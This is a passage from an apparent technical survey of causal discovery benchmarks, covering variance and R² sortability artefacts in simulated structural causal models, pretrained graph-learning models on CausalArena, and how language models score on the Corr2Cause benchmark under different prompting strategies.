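Here k runs over path lengths, and the inner sums run over all pairs with a directed path of k arrows from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. The function inc is 1 if the first variance is smaller, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if the first is larger. A varsortability of 1 means sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means sorting does no better than chance. The unit-weight chain has a varsortability of 1. If its variances were 1, 3 and 2 instead, two of the three pairs would be in the right order and v would be ⅔.

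This formula counts a pair more than once if the pair is joined by paths of different lengths. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, count each pair once, which changes the values but not the overall pattern.

With common settings, varsortability averaged above 0.94 in linear simulations and above 0.71 in non-linear ones. On the Sachs protein data it was 0.57, close to chance.

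The 2021 paper also turned the pattern into a baseline algorithm, *sortnregress*. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on all those with smaller variances using a sparse regression, which sets weak coefficients to zero, and draws an arrow for each coefficient that remains. It takes about twenty lines of code and is not a serious method of causal discovery, so an algorithm that cannot beat it on a benchmark has not shown that it does anything more sophisticated.

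### NOTEARS and GOLEM on standardised data

NOTEARS, published in 2018, treated causal discovery as continuous optimisation. It starts with every coefficient at zero and adjusts them all together to reduce the squared error, under a constraint that rules out loops. GOLEM, from 2020, is similar but maximises a Gaussian likelihood. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes that all variables have equal noise variances, while GOLEM-NV lets the variances differ.

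On raw simulated data with 50 variables, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV recovered graphs close to the truth, and sortnregress did about as well. When Reisach and colleagues standardised the same data, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV did far worse, and sortnregress did only about as well as an algorithm that orders the variables at random.

The researchers found the same drop when they compared the algorithms' output with the true equivalence class, using graphs of 10 variables. This comparison addresses a possible objection that the original test is unfair because, with Gaussian noise of unequal variances, observations identify only the equivalence class.

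GOLEM-NV improved on standardised data, which fits the researchers' explanation of the optimisation. In GOLEM-EV, after the first step, the adjustments tend to be larger for arrows pointing at variables with large remaining errors, which are mostly those with large variances. When the penalty on loops forces a choice between A→B and B→A, the arrow towards the variable with the larger variance tends to survive. NOTEARS takes different steps but has a similar bias. GOLEM-NV divides each variable's error by its size, so its first step favours arrows towards variables with small variances, which is usually the wrong direction in these simulations. Standardising removes both biases. The researchers only conjecture that the first steps are decisive, but the conjecture predicts the direction of the change for all three algorithms.

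Non-linear simulations have the same weakness. For graphs of one common type, drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable with a larger variance gave the wrong answer about an intervention for an average of 7.7 pairs of variables, compared with 27.9 when the variables were ordered randomly.

### The Causality 4 Climate competition

The Causality 4 Climate competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, had already produced a puzzling result of this kind. Entrants had to find the causal links in time series with features typical of weather and climate data. The winners, Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues, used four simple algorithms, described in *Causal structure learning from time series* (2020), that regress present values on past values and rank the possible links by the size of the regression coefficients. These algorithms came first in 18 of the 34 categories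 and a close second in 13 more.

The winners' accuracy fell considerably if they normalised the data first or ranked links by statistical significance instead of coefficient size. That is odd, because significance is the usual measure of whether a coefficient differs from zero. They reproduced the effect in simulations with 50 variables. When variances rose along the causal order, raw coefficients identified links better than significance tests did. When they rescaled the model so that all variances were equal, the two methods did about equally well, and when variances fell along the order, significance tests did better.

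Weichwald and colleagues suggest that the sizes of raw coefficients may be informative when variables share a natural scale, such as air pressure measured at several places, but they do not recommend using raw coefficients for all data. Herman and colleagues answer that this depends on whether real effects vary more than their causes, and they regard that pattern as an artefact of simulation. They are surely right about variables in unrelated units, since a change of unit can reverse the order. Whether they are right about variables in the same unit is an empirical question that a simulated competition cannot settle.

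### Why standardising is not enough

To remedy this, many researchers now standardise simulated data before giving them to an algorithm. This makes all the variances equal but leaves the correlations unchanged. In 2023 Reisach and colleagues showed that R² also contains information about the causal order. R² is the share of a variable's variance explained by a regression on all the other variables. It has no units, so rescaling does not affect it.

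In the unit-weight chain, R² is 0.50 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.67 for C. Sorting by R² gives the order A, C, B, which correctly puts A first but swaps B and C. B has the higher R² because two neighbours help predict it, while C has only one. Two of the three cause-and-effect pairs are in the right order, so the chain's *R²-sortability*, defined like varsortability but with R² in place of variance, is ⅔.

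The trace gets stronger in longer chains. The tenth variable has a variance of 10, of which its own noise contributes only 1, so its predecessor determines 90% of it. For the hundredth variable, the share is 99%. Standardising scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so these shares don't change. Reisach and his co-authors proved that R² at the end of a chain tends to 1 as the chain grows, if the average logarithm of the coefficients' absolute values is positive. For absolute values spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, that average is about 0.16, so the usual simulation setup meets the condition.

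The correlations reveal the direction too. The two chains and the fork have identical correlations when their standardised coefficients are equal, but the recipe makes the correlations differ. If every raw coefficient and noise variance is 1, the correlations of A with B and of B with C are 0.71 and 0.82 in the chain A→B→C, 0.82 and 0.71 in the reversed chain, and 0.71 and 0.71 in the fork. Anyone who knows the recipe can identify the graph from the correlations, although the three graphs belong to the same equivalence class.

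The recipe normally draws its coefficients at random, which makes the inference less certain, but it is still right more often than not. The 2021 paper tested a rule that orients a chain in the direction its correlations grow. On standardised data with coefficients between 0.5 and 2, the rule got 73% of three-variable chains right, 87% of five-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains, where guessing would get 50%. With coefficients between 0.1 and 0.9, it got only about 56% right at any of these lengths, so how easily the direction can be inferred depends on the coefficient range.

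A second baseline, *R²-SortnRegress*, works like sortnregress but sorts the variables by R². Its inventors tested it on standardised data from 1,000 simulated systems of 20 variables, half with Erdős–Rényi graphs and half with scale-free ones. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an R²-sortability near 1, it beat the PC algorithm and matched or beat FGES, an established method that searches for the best-scoring graph. On scale-free graphs, it beat both except where R²-sortability was lowest.

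It is unknown whether real data have the same pattern. R²-sortability was 0.82 on the Sachs data, but that figure relies on a disputed answer key, and sorting by R² did not recover the graph well. The graphs from this baseline were on average 14.4 changes away from the key, compared with 11.4 for PC and 17 for a graph with no arrows. Reisach and his co-authors recommend that benchmark builders report R²-sortability and the baseline's score alongside their results. This takes almost no extra work and would show readers how much of a score could have come from sorting alone.

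### Repairing the simulator

Builders can also standardise each variable while generating the data, before it affects the next one. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* and call the result an internally standardised structural causal model, or iSCM. In the unit-weight chain, the program generates B from A, rescales B to variance 1, and only then uses it to generate C. Noise now makes up half the variance of both B and C, and in a longer chain it would also make up half the variance of the hundredth variable.

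The chain, the reversed chain and the fork then all have correlations of 0.71 between neighbours and 0.50 between A and C, so knowing the recipe no longer helps to tell them apart. Ormaniec and colleagues proved this for all forests (graphs without loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows) when the noise is Gaussian with equal variances. By contrast, they proved that if the data are standardised only at the end and all coefficients exceed 1 in size, the correlations in a forest are enough to determine the direction of every link that the equivalence class leaves undirected, except for at most one in each connected group of such links.

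Losing the information in the variances may be only part of the reason NOTEARS collapsed. In their experiments, it did better on iSCM data than on ordinary standardised data, although the variances don't reveal the causal order in either. They suspected that noise levels were responsible, because NOTEARS works best when these are similar, and ordinary standardisation leaves variables late in the causal order with almost no noise. To check, they built systems that kept the raw data's varsortability of 0.99 but had the noise levels of either ordinary standardised data or iSCM data. NOTEARS again did better with the iSCM noise levels.

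The guarantee for iSCMs does not extend beyond forests, and it fails even for a graph in which three variables are all linked. Herman and colleagues also found that in denser graphs, the R² of variables in iSCMs tends to fall along the causal order instead of rising, which an algorithm could exploit just as easily.

They propose three requirements for a better simulator. It should be unitless, so the choice of scale carries no information. It should be Markov-consistent, meaning the strength of an arrow does not depend on remote parts of the graph. It should also be unrestricted, so coefficients can be arbitrarily large or small relative to each other and to the noise. Their generator draws coefficients and noise variances from a distribution chosen to meet all three requirements.

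| Way of generating data | Variance along the causal order | R² along the causal order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | Rises | Rises |
| Standard recipe, standardised at the end | Constant | Rises |
| Rescaling as if each variable's causes were independent (2020) | Falls with its inventors' coefficients | Falls with its inventors' coefficients |
| Fixing noise at half of each variable's variance (2022) | No trend | Falls, as strongly as it rises in the standard recipe |
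| iSCM (2024) | Constant | Little trend in sparse graphs, falls in dense ones |
| Unitless Markov-consistent generation (2025) | Constant | Should fall slightly |

The last entry is deliberate. Herman and colleagues argue that R² should fall slightly along the causal order in any data that a structural causal model describes, so a realistic simulator should reproduce the trend. There is too little evidence from real systems to confirm this. The Sachs data suggest the opposite, and Herman and colleagues cite work on two real time series, one from a river and one from one of the causal chambers, that lie at opposite extremes.

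Their method also doesn't change the first step of the recipe, generating a random graph. Researchers choose which variables to measure for a reason, and Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks don't reflect that choice. Even with ideal coefficients, the simulated graphs may be nothing like the ones scientists want to find.

### Models pretrained on simulated graphs

The simulator matters even more for a newer kind of algorithm, a neural network trained on many simulated datasets together with their true graphs. The trained network takes a new dataset and outputs a graph, often in a fraction of a second. Training favors anything that helps predict the simulated graphs, so the network can learn to use a pattern like rising R² even if its developers don't know about it.

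Ormaniec and colleagues found signs of this in AVICI, a pretrained model from 2022. Versions trained on data standardised at the end did worse on iSCM data, just as R²-SortnRegress did. The researchers say only that AVICI may be exploiting the pattern. The drop may have other causes, because networks can do worse on unfamiliar data and the iSCM data differed from the training data in more than R².

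A benchmark for such models has to ask how closely the test generator resembles the training generator. CausalArena, released in September 2026, tries to do so by using three families of structural causal models:

- **Synthetic:** 1,000 systems of 10 to 100 variables, covering 10 types of graph, 16 types of equation and 15 types of noise.
- **Operational:** 100 systems modelled on processes in fields such as health care, manufacturing and transport. In one, wildfire smoke raises the reading of an air monitor, which can trigger an official alert, which in turn changes how long people spend outdoors.
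- **Formula-based:** 100 systems built around scientific equations. One computes air pressure at sea level from a barometer reading, the height of the station and the temperature.

Language models helped write and review the second and third families. The published results use all 1,200 systems, including the private half of each family, which the builders keep for a leaderboard and will release gradually. Li and colleagues gave each of 18 methods 1,000 rows of standardised observations per system. The table shows average F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method found.

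| Method | Type | Synthetic | Operational | Formula-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | Pretrained | 62 | 63 | 52 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained | 50 | 42 | 47 |
| GIES | Graph search | 48 | 55 | 47 |
| CDFM | Pretrained | 42 | 43 | 41 |
| CauScale | Pretrained | 41 | 25 | 21 |
| CDIS | Graph search | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| AVICI | Pretrained | 32 | 28 | 33 |
| PC | Graph search | 31 | 33 | 22 |
| NOTEARS | Continuous optimisation | 28 | 20 | 18 |
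| Random order, then regression | Control | 28 | 25 | 20 |

NOTEARS does no better than the control on any family, as its earlier failure on standardised data would suggest. Li and colleagues stress how much the ranking changes. CauScale drops from joint fifth of 18 on the synthetic systems to joint twelfth on the other two families, while AVICI rises from thirteenth on the synthetic systems to fifth on the formula-based ones. But the same four methods take the top four places in every family, and FoundCause always comes first. When methods are ranked by the number of wrong arrows instead of F1, TabCausal leads on the formula-based systems and FoundCause is fifth. TabCausal comes from the same team as the benchmark, though it does not lead on F1 here.

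The formula-based systems were hard for PC and CDIS, perhaps partly because the builders computed variables exactly from their causes. Such a variable adds no information once its causes are known, so it can look unrelated to its own effects. This violates faithfulness, an assumption these methods rely on.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar systems

Some of the synthetic results seem to reflect how a model was trained. CauScale was trained on graphs with up to hundreds of variables, and it is the only method that scores higher on larger graphs, rising from 35 with 10 variables to 48 with 100. AVICI falls to 16 with 100 variables. CauScale does worse when given more data, dropping from 41 at its best to 35 with 10,000 rows. Extra rows from the same system add information, so the score probably drops because the table no longer resembles the ones CauScale was trained on.

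Li and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly. They used papers and code to list the types of graph, equation, noise and starting variable in each model's training data. FoundCause's list includes 13 of CausalArena's 16 equation types, and CauScale's includes 3. They then compared each model with the average of four graph-search methods, separately for listed and unlisted types. FoundCause was about 60% ahead on both. TabCausal was 22% ahead on unlisted types, about four points less than on listed ones. AVICI was behind the graph-search methods, by six points more on unlisted types than on listed ones.

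This suggests that FoundCause's lead does not come only from training on the same ingredients. The test is mild, though, because it changes one ingredient at a time, so a system with an unfamiliar type of noise may still have a familiar graph and familiar equations.

Real data provide a harsher test. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, FoundCause, the best method on simulated data, lost two-thirds of its F1 score and fell to 21. CDFM, which ranked only fourth on the simulated data, lost almost nothing and scored 39, while TabCausal scored 34. The new ranking is not reliable either, because causal graphs for real data are open to doubt and scores varied widely between datasets. Still, doubtful graphs affect all the methods, and they do not obviously explain why FoundCause lost so much more than CDFM.

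Holding back half of the systems prevents a model from memorising them, but it can still learn how the builders made them. The private synthetic systems come from the same generator as the public ones, and the paper describes the generator's settings in detail, so a developer could train on a million similar systems without seeing a private one. Li and colleagues accept that they can't permanently rule out overlap. They ask developers to disclose their training data, and plan to keep adding new systems.

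## Questions that state correlations and ask for causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark for language models. Each question states in words which variables are correlated and which are independent, and asks whether a causal claim about two of them follows. The questions contain no numbers, so a model can't exploit variances or R². The variables are called A, B, C and so on, so knowledge of the subject doesn't help either. The answer key is also more reliable than one for real proteins, because every answer follows by logic from the stated independences and a few standard assumptions.

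### From graphs to questions

The program that builds the benchmark lists every directed graph without cycles that has two to six variables. It keeps only one of any graphs that differ just in their variable names, which leaves 6,325. It then uses d-separation to find the independences each graph implies, and groups graphs with the same independences into 2,376 equivalence classes.

Each class gets one description in words. It opens by supposing "a closed system" of variables, which rules out hidden common causes, and goes on to list the correlations and independences. The program then poses six hypotheses about every pair of variables. For A and B, they are:

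- A directly causes B.
- B directly causes A.
- A causes B, but only through other variables.
- B causes A, but only through other variables.
- A and B have a common effect.
- A and B have a common cause.

The correct answer is "yes" if the hypothesis is true in every graph of the class, and "no" otherwise. N variables form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so each class yields 3N(N−1) questions.

| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Questions per class | Questions | Share of "yes" | Questions in the test set |
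|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0% | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 90 | 3.3% | 48 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 36 | 720 | 7.5% | 72 |
| 5 | 302 | 142 | 60 | 8,520 | 13.0% | 514 |
| 6 | 5,984 | 2,207 | 90 | 198,630 | 18.9% | 522 |

The share of "yes" answers rises with graph size, probably because larger graphs have more colliders, which fix the directions of arrows. Six-variable questions make up over 95% of all questions, so the builders gave smaller graphs more weight in the test set. Even so, *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) counts only 180 "yes" answers among the 1,162 test questions, with at most three at each size below five variables. A model could get every three-variable chain, fork and collider wrong with hardly any effect on its score.

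The first version of the benchmark contained every question twice, sometimes in different words, because "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" are the same claim. Version 2.0 removed the duplicates, which cut the benchmark exactly in half. Jin and colleagues used the first version for their published scores, but they expect the change to make almost no difference.

Version 2.0 did not fix a wording problem in one hypothesis. For indirect causes, it picks at random between "A causes something else which causes D" and "A is a cause for D, but not a direct one", which are not equivalent. In the graph with the arrows A→C, B→C, C→D and A→D, which is the only graph in its class, A affects D both directly and through C. Read literally, the first wording is true. But the builders define an indirect cause as one that is not also a direct cause, so by their definition the answer is "no".

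### All ninety questions about three variables

Three variables allow six graphs: no arrows, one arrow, a chain, a fork, a collider, and a graph in which all three variables are linked. The chain and the fork belong to the same class, so there are five classes and, at 18 questions each, 90 questions. The table sorts the answers and divides the "no" answers into hypotheses that are false in every graph of the class and hypotheses that are true in some of its graphs but not all. It counts the graphs in each class with the variables' names held fixed.

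| Class | Graphs | Pattern in the description | "Yes" | "No": false in every graph | "No": true in some graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1 | All variables independent | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One link (A–B) | 2 | A and B correlate, C is independent of both | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Chain or fork (A–B–C) | 3 | All pairs correlate, A and C are independent given B | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Collider (A→C←B) | 1 | A and B each correlate with C but not with each other | 3 | 15 | 0 |
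| All three linked | 6 | All pairs correlate, no independences | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | | | 3 | 66 | 21 |

Only one graph fits the collider's description, so every hypothesis about it has a definite answer. Three of the 18 are true: A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect. These are the only "yes" answers among the 90.

Three graphs fit the description of the chain or fork. "B directly causes C" is true in the chain A→B→C and in the fork A←B→C, but false in the reversed chain A←B←C, so the answer is "no". "A and C have a common cause" is true only in the fork, so the answer is also "no". The answer is "no" for the other five open hypotheses too, because each is false in at least one of the three graphs.

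The chain and the fork would produce identical text and identical answers, so the builders write only one set of questions for both. No question can test whether a model tells them apart, and a model that answers as if it could will lose marks. If it reads every such description as the chain A→B→C, it will wrongly accept that A directly causes B, that B directly causes C, and that A indirectly causes C.

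A "no" in Corr2Cause can mean that the claim is false or that the evidence doesn't settle it. In a chain or fork with B in the middle, "A directly causes C" is false because A and C have no direct link, while "B directly causes C" could be true or false. The benchmark labels both "no", so a model that wrongly concludes that B has no effect on C is still scored as correct. Corr2Cause rewards models for not drawing unsupported conclusions, but doesn't test whether they know which claims remain possible.

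### Scores for answering without reading

A model that always answers "no" gets 84.77% of the original test questions right. Jin and colleagues therefore use F1 as their main measure. That model's F1 score is 0 because it identifies none of the valid claims.

F1 has the opposite weakness. A model that always answers "yes" finds every valid claim, and 15.23% of its "yes" answers are right, so it scores

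F1 = 2 × 15.23 × 100 / (15.23 + 100) = 26.4

The paper's baselines include random guessing, which scores 20.38 if both answers are equally likely, but they don't include always answering "yes". One of the tested models, GPT-3 Curie, answered "yes" to every question, so its score can serve as that baseline.

### The first results, from 2023

Jin and colleagues tested 17 existing models. GPT-4 scored 29.08, less than three points above the score for always answering "yes". The best score was 33.38, from a version of the much smaller model BART that had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

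GPT-4's mistakes depended heavily on the type of hypothesis. It answered "yes" to none of the valid claims about direct causes. It answered "yes" to every valid claim about common causes, but only 11.5% of its "yes" answers on those claims were correct. A model that had learned little more than that correlation is not causation might produce this pattern, because it would reject direct causes and accept common causes indiscriminately.

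The prompt also held the models back by asking them to answer just "Yes" or "No", which left no room for working, and a six-variable question can take dozens of steps. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples and asked it to think step by step, its score rose only from 21.69 to 25.44, still below the result of answering "yes" every time. These scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but they show how little of the task a model of that time could do without writing out the steps.

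### Training on the benchmark

Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own questions gave very different results. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, another small model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 94.74. Jin and colleagues then changed the test questions without changing their meaning, and did not retrain the models.

RoBERTa's score fell to 55.45 when the hypotheses were paraphrased, for example by replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects". In a separate test, the variables were renamed from the other end of the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and RoBERTa's score fell to 67.87. Some models did even worse with the new names. GPT2-Large, for example, dropped from 94.29 to 31.99.

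The researchers had suspected shortcuts after counting how often each phrase appeared with each answer. For instance, the words "a cause for" appear mostly in questions whose answer is "no". The way they built the benchmark suggests two more shortcuts.

Each class has one description, and the builders split the questions at random. On average, they held back fewer than one of the 90 questions about a typical six-variable description for testing or development. Almost every six-variable description in the test set therefore also appears in the training set, with other hypotheses. A model can learn which hypotheses are true of a description it has already seen, without ever working out a graph from a new description.

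The letters may also reveal answers. To avoid loops, the program draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. The paper does not mention shuffling the names afterwards. If they were not shuffled, no later letter causes an earlier one in the original graph, so the answer to any hypothesis that one does is always "no". A third of all questions could then be answered without reading the description.

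Renaming A, B and C as Z, Y and X reverses the alphabetical order, so a model that had learned this rule would start rejecting valid claims. RoBERTa's errors fit that explanation. With the new names, it identified only 30% and 18% of the valid claims in the two types of question about indirect causes, down from 94% and 100%. Its "yes" answers to these questions were still usually right. This doesn't prove that the model used alphabetical order, because the new letters were also unfamiliar.

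Jin and colleagues recommend using Corr2Cause to test models that have not been trained on it, and adding the altered questions when testing fine-tuned models.

### Leading a model through the algorithm

Since then, most researchers have prompted models with a way to solve the problem instead of changing their weights. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces PC-SubQ, which splits the task into eight fixed questions that follow the PC algorithm. The model builds the graph in the first seven questions, four of which are only for finding the colliders, and judges the hypothesis in the eighth. Each question comes with worked examples, with 11 for the last. The model normally sees only its answers to earlier questions, not the reasoning behind them.

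PC-SubQ improved on ordinary prompting for all five models in the study, and its scores held up when the researchers renamed variables or paraphrased the questions. But Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar point out that most of these models still scored below 50.

Their own 2025 study tested models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.28 when a single prompt outlined the PC algorithm, and 83.83 when the algorithm's four stages were given in four separate prompts. The proportion of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 70% to 91%, and the proportion of valid claims it found rose from 63% to 78%. It also used about 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per question instead of 4,000. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 64.57 to 79.83. A small program passed each stage's answer on to the next and repeated the prompt if the format was wrong, but the models did the causal reasoning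 themselves.

Both models found the links almost perfectly and made more mistakes later, when orienting the remaining arrows and judging the hypothesis. Older models failed at finding the links. In related tests, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar asked Llama 3.3 and several GPT-4 models for the links alone, and the models performed much worse on larger graphs.

A comparison of Llama 3.3 with a reasoning model derived from it suggests why. A single independence statement is enough to remove a link, but Llama often seemed to need several. The descriptions contained an average of 4.1 such statements for the pairs it judged correctly and 2.9 for the pairs it got wrong. The reasoning model rechecked its decisions many times and made no mistakes on about 100 descriptions. The researchers had picked those descriptions because Llama failed on them, so the difference between the models is larger than it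 would be on a random sample.

### Results from 2026

Sun and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. Their baseline is a single prompt that explains the PC algorithm and asks for an answer. In their method, Structured Thinking, the model first fills in a form with the links, the colliders and the direction of each arrow. It is then given the completed form and judges the hypothesis from it. This raised the average score of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 77.5 to 86.5 over three runs, with gains in single runs ranging from 4 to 13 points.

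| Year | Model | Help given | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Any model that always answers "yes" | None | 26.4 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | None, one-word answer | 29.1 |
| 2023 | RoBERTa-Large MNLI | Training on the benchmark | 94.7 |
| 2023 | The same, hypotheses paraphrased | Training on the benchmark | 55.5 |
| 2023 | The same, variables renamed | Training on the benchmark | 67.9 |
| 2025 | o3-mini | Algorithm in one prompt | 66.3 |
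| 2025 | o3-mini | Algorithm in four prompts | 83.8 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | Algorithm in one prompt | 77.5 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | Algorithm, graph written down first | 86.5 |
| 2026 | Gemma-4-31B | Algorithm in one prompt | 85.4 |
| 2026 | Gemma-4-31B | Algorithm, graph written down first | 87.4 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Algorithm in one prompt | 85.4 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Algorithm, graph written down first | 88.6 |

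The prompts differ between studies, so small differences in scores between years mean little. The fine-tuned RoBERTa still has the highest score on the original questions, but it falls behind Qwen on the altered ones. In a single run with the one-prompt baseline, Qwen scored 73.0 on the original test, 72.3 with renamed variables and 75.4 with paraphrased hypotheses. With the written graph, it scored 86.4, 82.8 and 84.2. Qwen's answers depend far less than RoBERTa's on particular words and letters.

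Sun and colleagues report only accuracy for a version of GPT-5.6. It scored about 91%, not far above the 84.5% that always answering "no" would score on the current test set. But they counted missing answers as wrong, and 64 of the 1,162 answers were missing. The model got about 96% of the questions it answered right. The other models in the table are small or mid-sized, so the table probably understates what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

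None of these models could run code. Sun and colleagues' reference program reads the description, runs the PC algorithm, lists every graph in the class and checks the hypothesis in each. A model that can write and run such a program should score close to 100. The test would then measure whether the model can turn a paragraph into input for a known algorithm, a useful skill but much easier than keeping track of a six-variable graph in prose.

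In a small trial on larger random graphs, with seven variables each, Qwen scored 28.4 with the one-prompt baseline and 91.9 when it wrote the graph down first. Half the answers in this trial were "yes", so always answering "yes" would have scored 66.7, and the two scores can't be compared with those from the main test. Most of the baseline's errors were valid claims it missed; it found only 18% of them. One extra variable should not make the problem so much harder, so the baseline's respectable score on the original benchmark may be a poor guide to its performance on larger graphs.

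### What the prompt contributes

Sun and colleagues also replaced the instructions for the PC algorithm with a simple request for a causal analysis. Qwen still filled in the form and answered in a second turn, but its score fell from 86.4 to 36.2, so about 50 points depended on being told how to build the graph.

Other models score about as low when they get only the question. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 32.3 for Qwen3-4B, 33.0 for Qwen3-8B and 34.5 for Qwen3-32B. The largest model is eight times the size of the smallest but scored only 2.2 points higher. If these are F1 scores, as is usual for Corr2Cause, all three models scored less than ten points above always answering "yes".

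We can't yet conclude that these models are unable to infer causes, because the instructions also contain the rules used to grade the answers. The answer key assumes faithfulness, but this assumption is not stated in the questions. Without it, any description could come from a graph in which all the variables are linked, in any order, with some effects cancelling exactly. No hypothesis is true in all of those graphs. A careful reader who did not assume faithfulness would therefore answer "no" to every question and get an F1 of 0.

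Researchers usually make this assumption, so it is a reasonable one to test. But a low score on the plain question could mean that the model hasn't learned the procedure, is using different assumptions from the examiners', or can't carry the procedure out. Including the instructions rules out the first two explanations, so the score then depends on whether the model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Models differ greatly in this. With the same one-prompt instructions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.2, Qwen3.5-27B 77.5 and GPT-5.4-mini 85.4.

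The benefit of writing the graph down is harder to determine, because the baseline's instructions contain a mistake. They tell the model to draw a collider wherever two unlinked variables are both linked to a third, without checking whether the third was needed to make the other two independent. Taken literally, this rule turns every chain and fork into a collider. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the omission.

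One control suggests that the mistake doesn't explain the gain. With the correct instructions but no request to write down a graph, Qwen3.6-27B scored 74.5, slightly less than the 75.9 it got with the faulty ones. With the correct instructions and a written graph, it scored 85.7. Another control, in which Qwen3.5-27B wrote out its analysis as ordinary prose before answering, is less convincing. The model did worse than the baseline, mostly because it accepted more false claims, but this control used the faulty rule, which would lead to that same error.

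There is good evidence that the model uses the graph it has written. In 192 cases, Sun and colleagues hid the description and replaced the correct graph with one that implied the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer in 90% of cases. When it could also see the original description, which contradicted the new graph, it switched in only 28%.

Most of the remaining errors came from the first turn. On 128 questions, replacing the model's graphs with correct ones raised accuracy from 93% to 97%, and the whole gain came from six questions on which the model had failed to produce a usable graph. Producing a usable graph depends partly on following the required format. When the researchers stopped enforcing that format, the share of usable graphs fell from 97% to 75%, although the usable ones were about as likely to be well formed as before.

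Training can also teach a model some of the steps that a prompt would otherwise have to supply. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 66,603 causal questions of other kinds, such as computing the effect of an intervention. The training included no Corr2Cause questions, but Qwen3-4B's score on Corr2Cause rose from 32.3 to 47.7 and Qwen3-8B's from 33.0 to 42.5. These scores are modest, but the models can't have improved by learning Corr2Cause's stock phrases or its alphabetical order, so the gains are better evidence of a general skill than RoBERTa's score of 94.74.

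### What the questions leave out

Corr2Cause always gives the model correct independences, so it tests only the reasoning that follows the statistical analysis. A researcher with real data has to decide which variables are independent from a finite sample, which can mislead. In the earlier example of a weak chain A→B→C, the test results matched those of a collider at B. Given a description of those results, a model that answered perfectly by Corr2Cause's rules would conclude that C directly causes B, when in fact B causes C.

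The answers also depend on the "closed system" assumption, which rules out hidden common causes. Two hidden common causes can produce the same pattern as a collider, so if the questions allowed for them, all three "yes" answers among the ninety questions would become "no". Jin and colleagues leave hidden common causes and larger graphs to future work. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) has since extended the benchmark to 24 variables.

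Corr2Cause also does not test whether a model can choose what to measure. The answer to its two-variable questions is never "yes". If a question adds a variable B that correlates with C but not with A, "A directly causes C" becomes a valid conclusion, just as the sprinkler data settled the arrows in the garden example. In practice, the difficult step is thinking of B and finding a way to measure it, but the benchmark's questions already include B.

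Replacing the letters with real things would bring the questions closer to ordinary reasoning, and Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 200 stories that do this as a trial. In one, eating junk food and watching television each correlate with obesity but not with each other, and the correct answer is that eating junk food directly affects obesity. Most people would give that answer without reading the correlations, and some might object that television and junk food tend to go together.

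## Questions about familiar events: inference or recalled knowledge

Corr2Cause calls its variables A, B and C, but most causal benchmarks for language models use real things, which makes the questions more natural but also lets a model answer from what it has read. For example, a model can say that altitude affects temperature without seeing any measurements, because many texts explain that mountains are cold. Its correct answer is not evidence that it could work out which of two variables causes the other when nobody has written about them.

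*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models can probably solve many of these benchmarks by retrieving domain knowledge. Benchmark designers have tried to prevent this with invented names, recent news, stories that contradict common sense, and similar questions with opposite answers. These methods all make recall harder but introduce new flaws.

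### The Tübingen pairs without the numbers

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. The prompts included the names of the two variables in each pair but not the data. GPT-4 got about 97% right, while the statistical methods described earlier, which use only the data, had scored between 63% and 83%.

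These scores measure different abilities, since a model can learn the common knowledge behind the labels from its training text. *Causal Parrots* (2023), which claims that language models merely repeat causal facts, argues that high accuracy on these pairs does not imply causal inference. It also notes that Mooij and colleagues do not guarantee that every label is correct. If more than about 3% of the labels are wrong, GPT-4's answers must have matched some of the incorrect labels.

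Kıcıman and colleagues also tested whether the models had seen the dataset itself. They gave the models the start of a row, including its number and the variable names, and asked for the rest. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4 filled in 61% of the remaining cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without an error. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 58% and 19%. The dataset was almost certainly in the training data, though according to the survey, memorisation only marginally influences the models' reasoning. The models could have known from other texts that mountains are cold even if they had failed this test completely.

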